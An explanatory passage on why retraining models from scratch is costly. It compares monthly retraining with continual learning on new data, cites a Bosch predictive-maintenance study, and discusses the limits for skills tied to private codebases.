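Frequently retraining a model from scratch is expensive. Suppose new data add 1% to the original training set each month. Retraining monthly for a year processes nearly 13 times the original data, whereas training only on the new data processes an amount equal to 12% of the original. Replaying an equal amount of old data to limit forgetting raises that to 24%. Retraining once at the end of the year would process about a tenth as much data as retraining monthly, but the model would be up to a year out of date.

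Some users can't keep the old data. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) studied machines at Bosch, where 25 product configurations entered production over five years. The sensors recorded too much data for the company to store it all and retrain repeatedly. Methods designed for continual learning cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning or a separate model for each configuration. That comparison doesn't show that continual learning beats full retraining where a company can afford it, and the problems were far smaller than running a chatbot.

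For a large AI company, the sceptic's answer is probably good enough for facts and routine procedures. It is weaker for skills that take long practice in one place, such as working on a large private codebase, because the owner may not let the AI developer train on the code and the notes may not capture what an experienced programmer knows. As long as an agent's experience stays in its notes, it adds nothing to the training data, so it gives the developer no reason to build a larger network.
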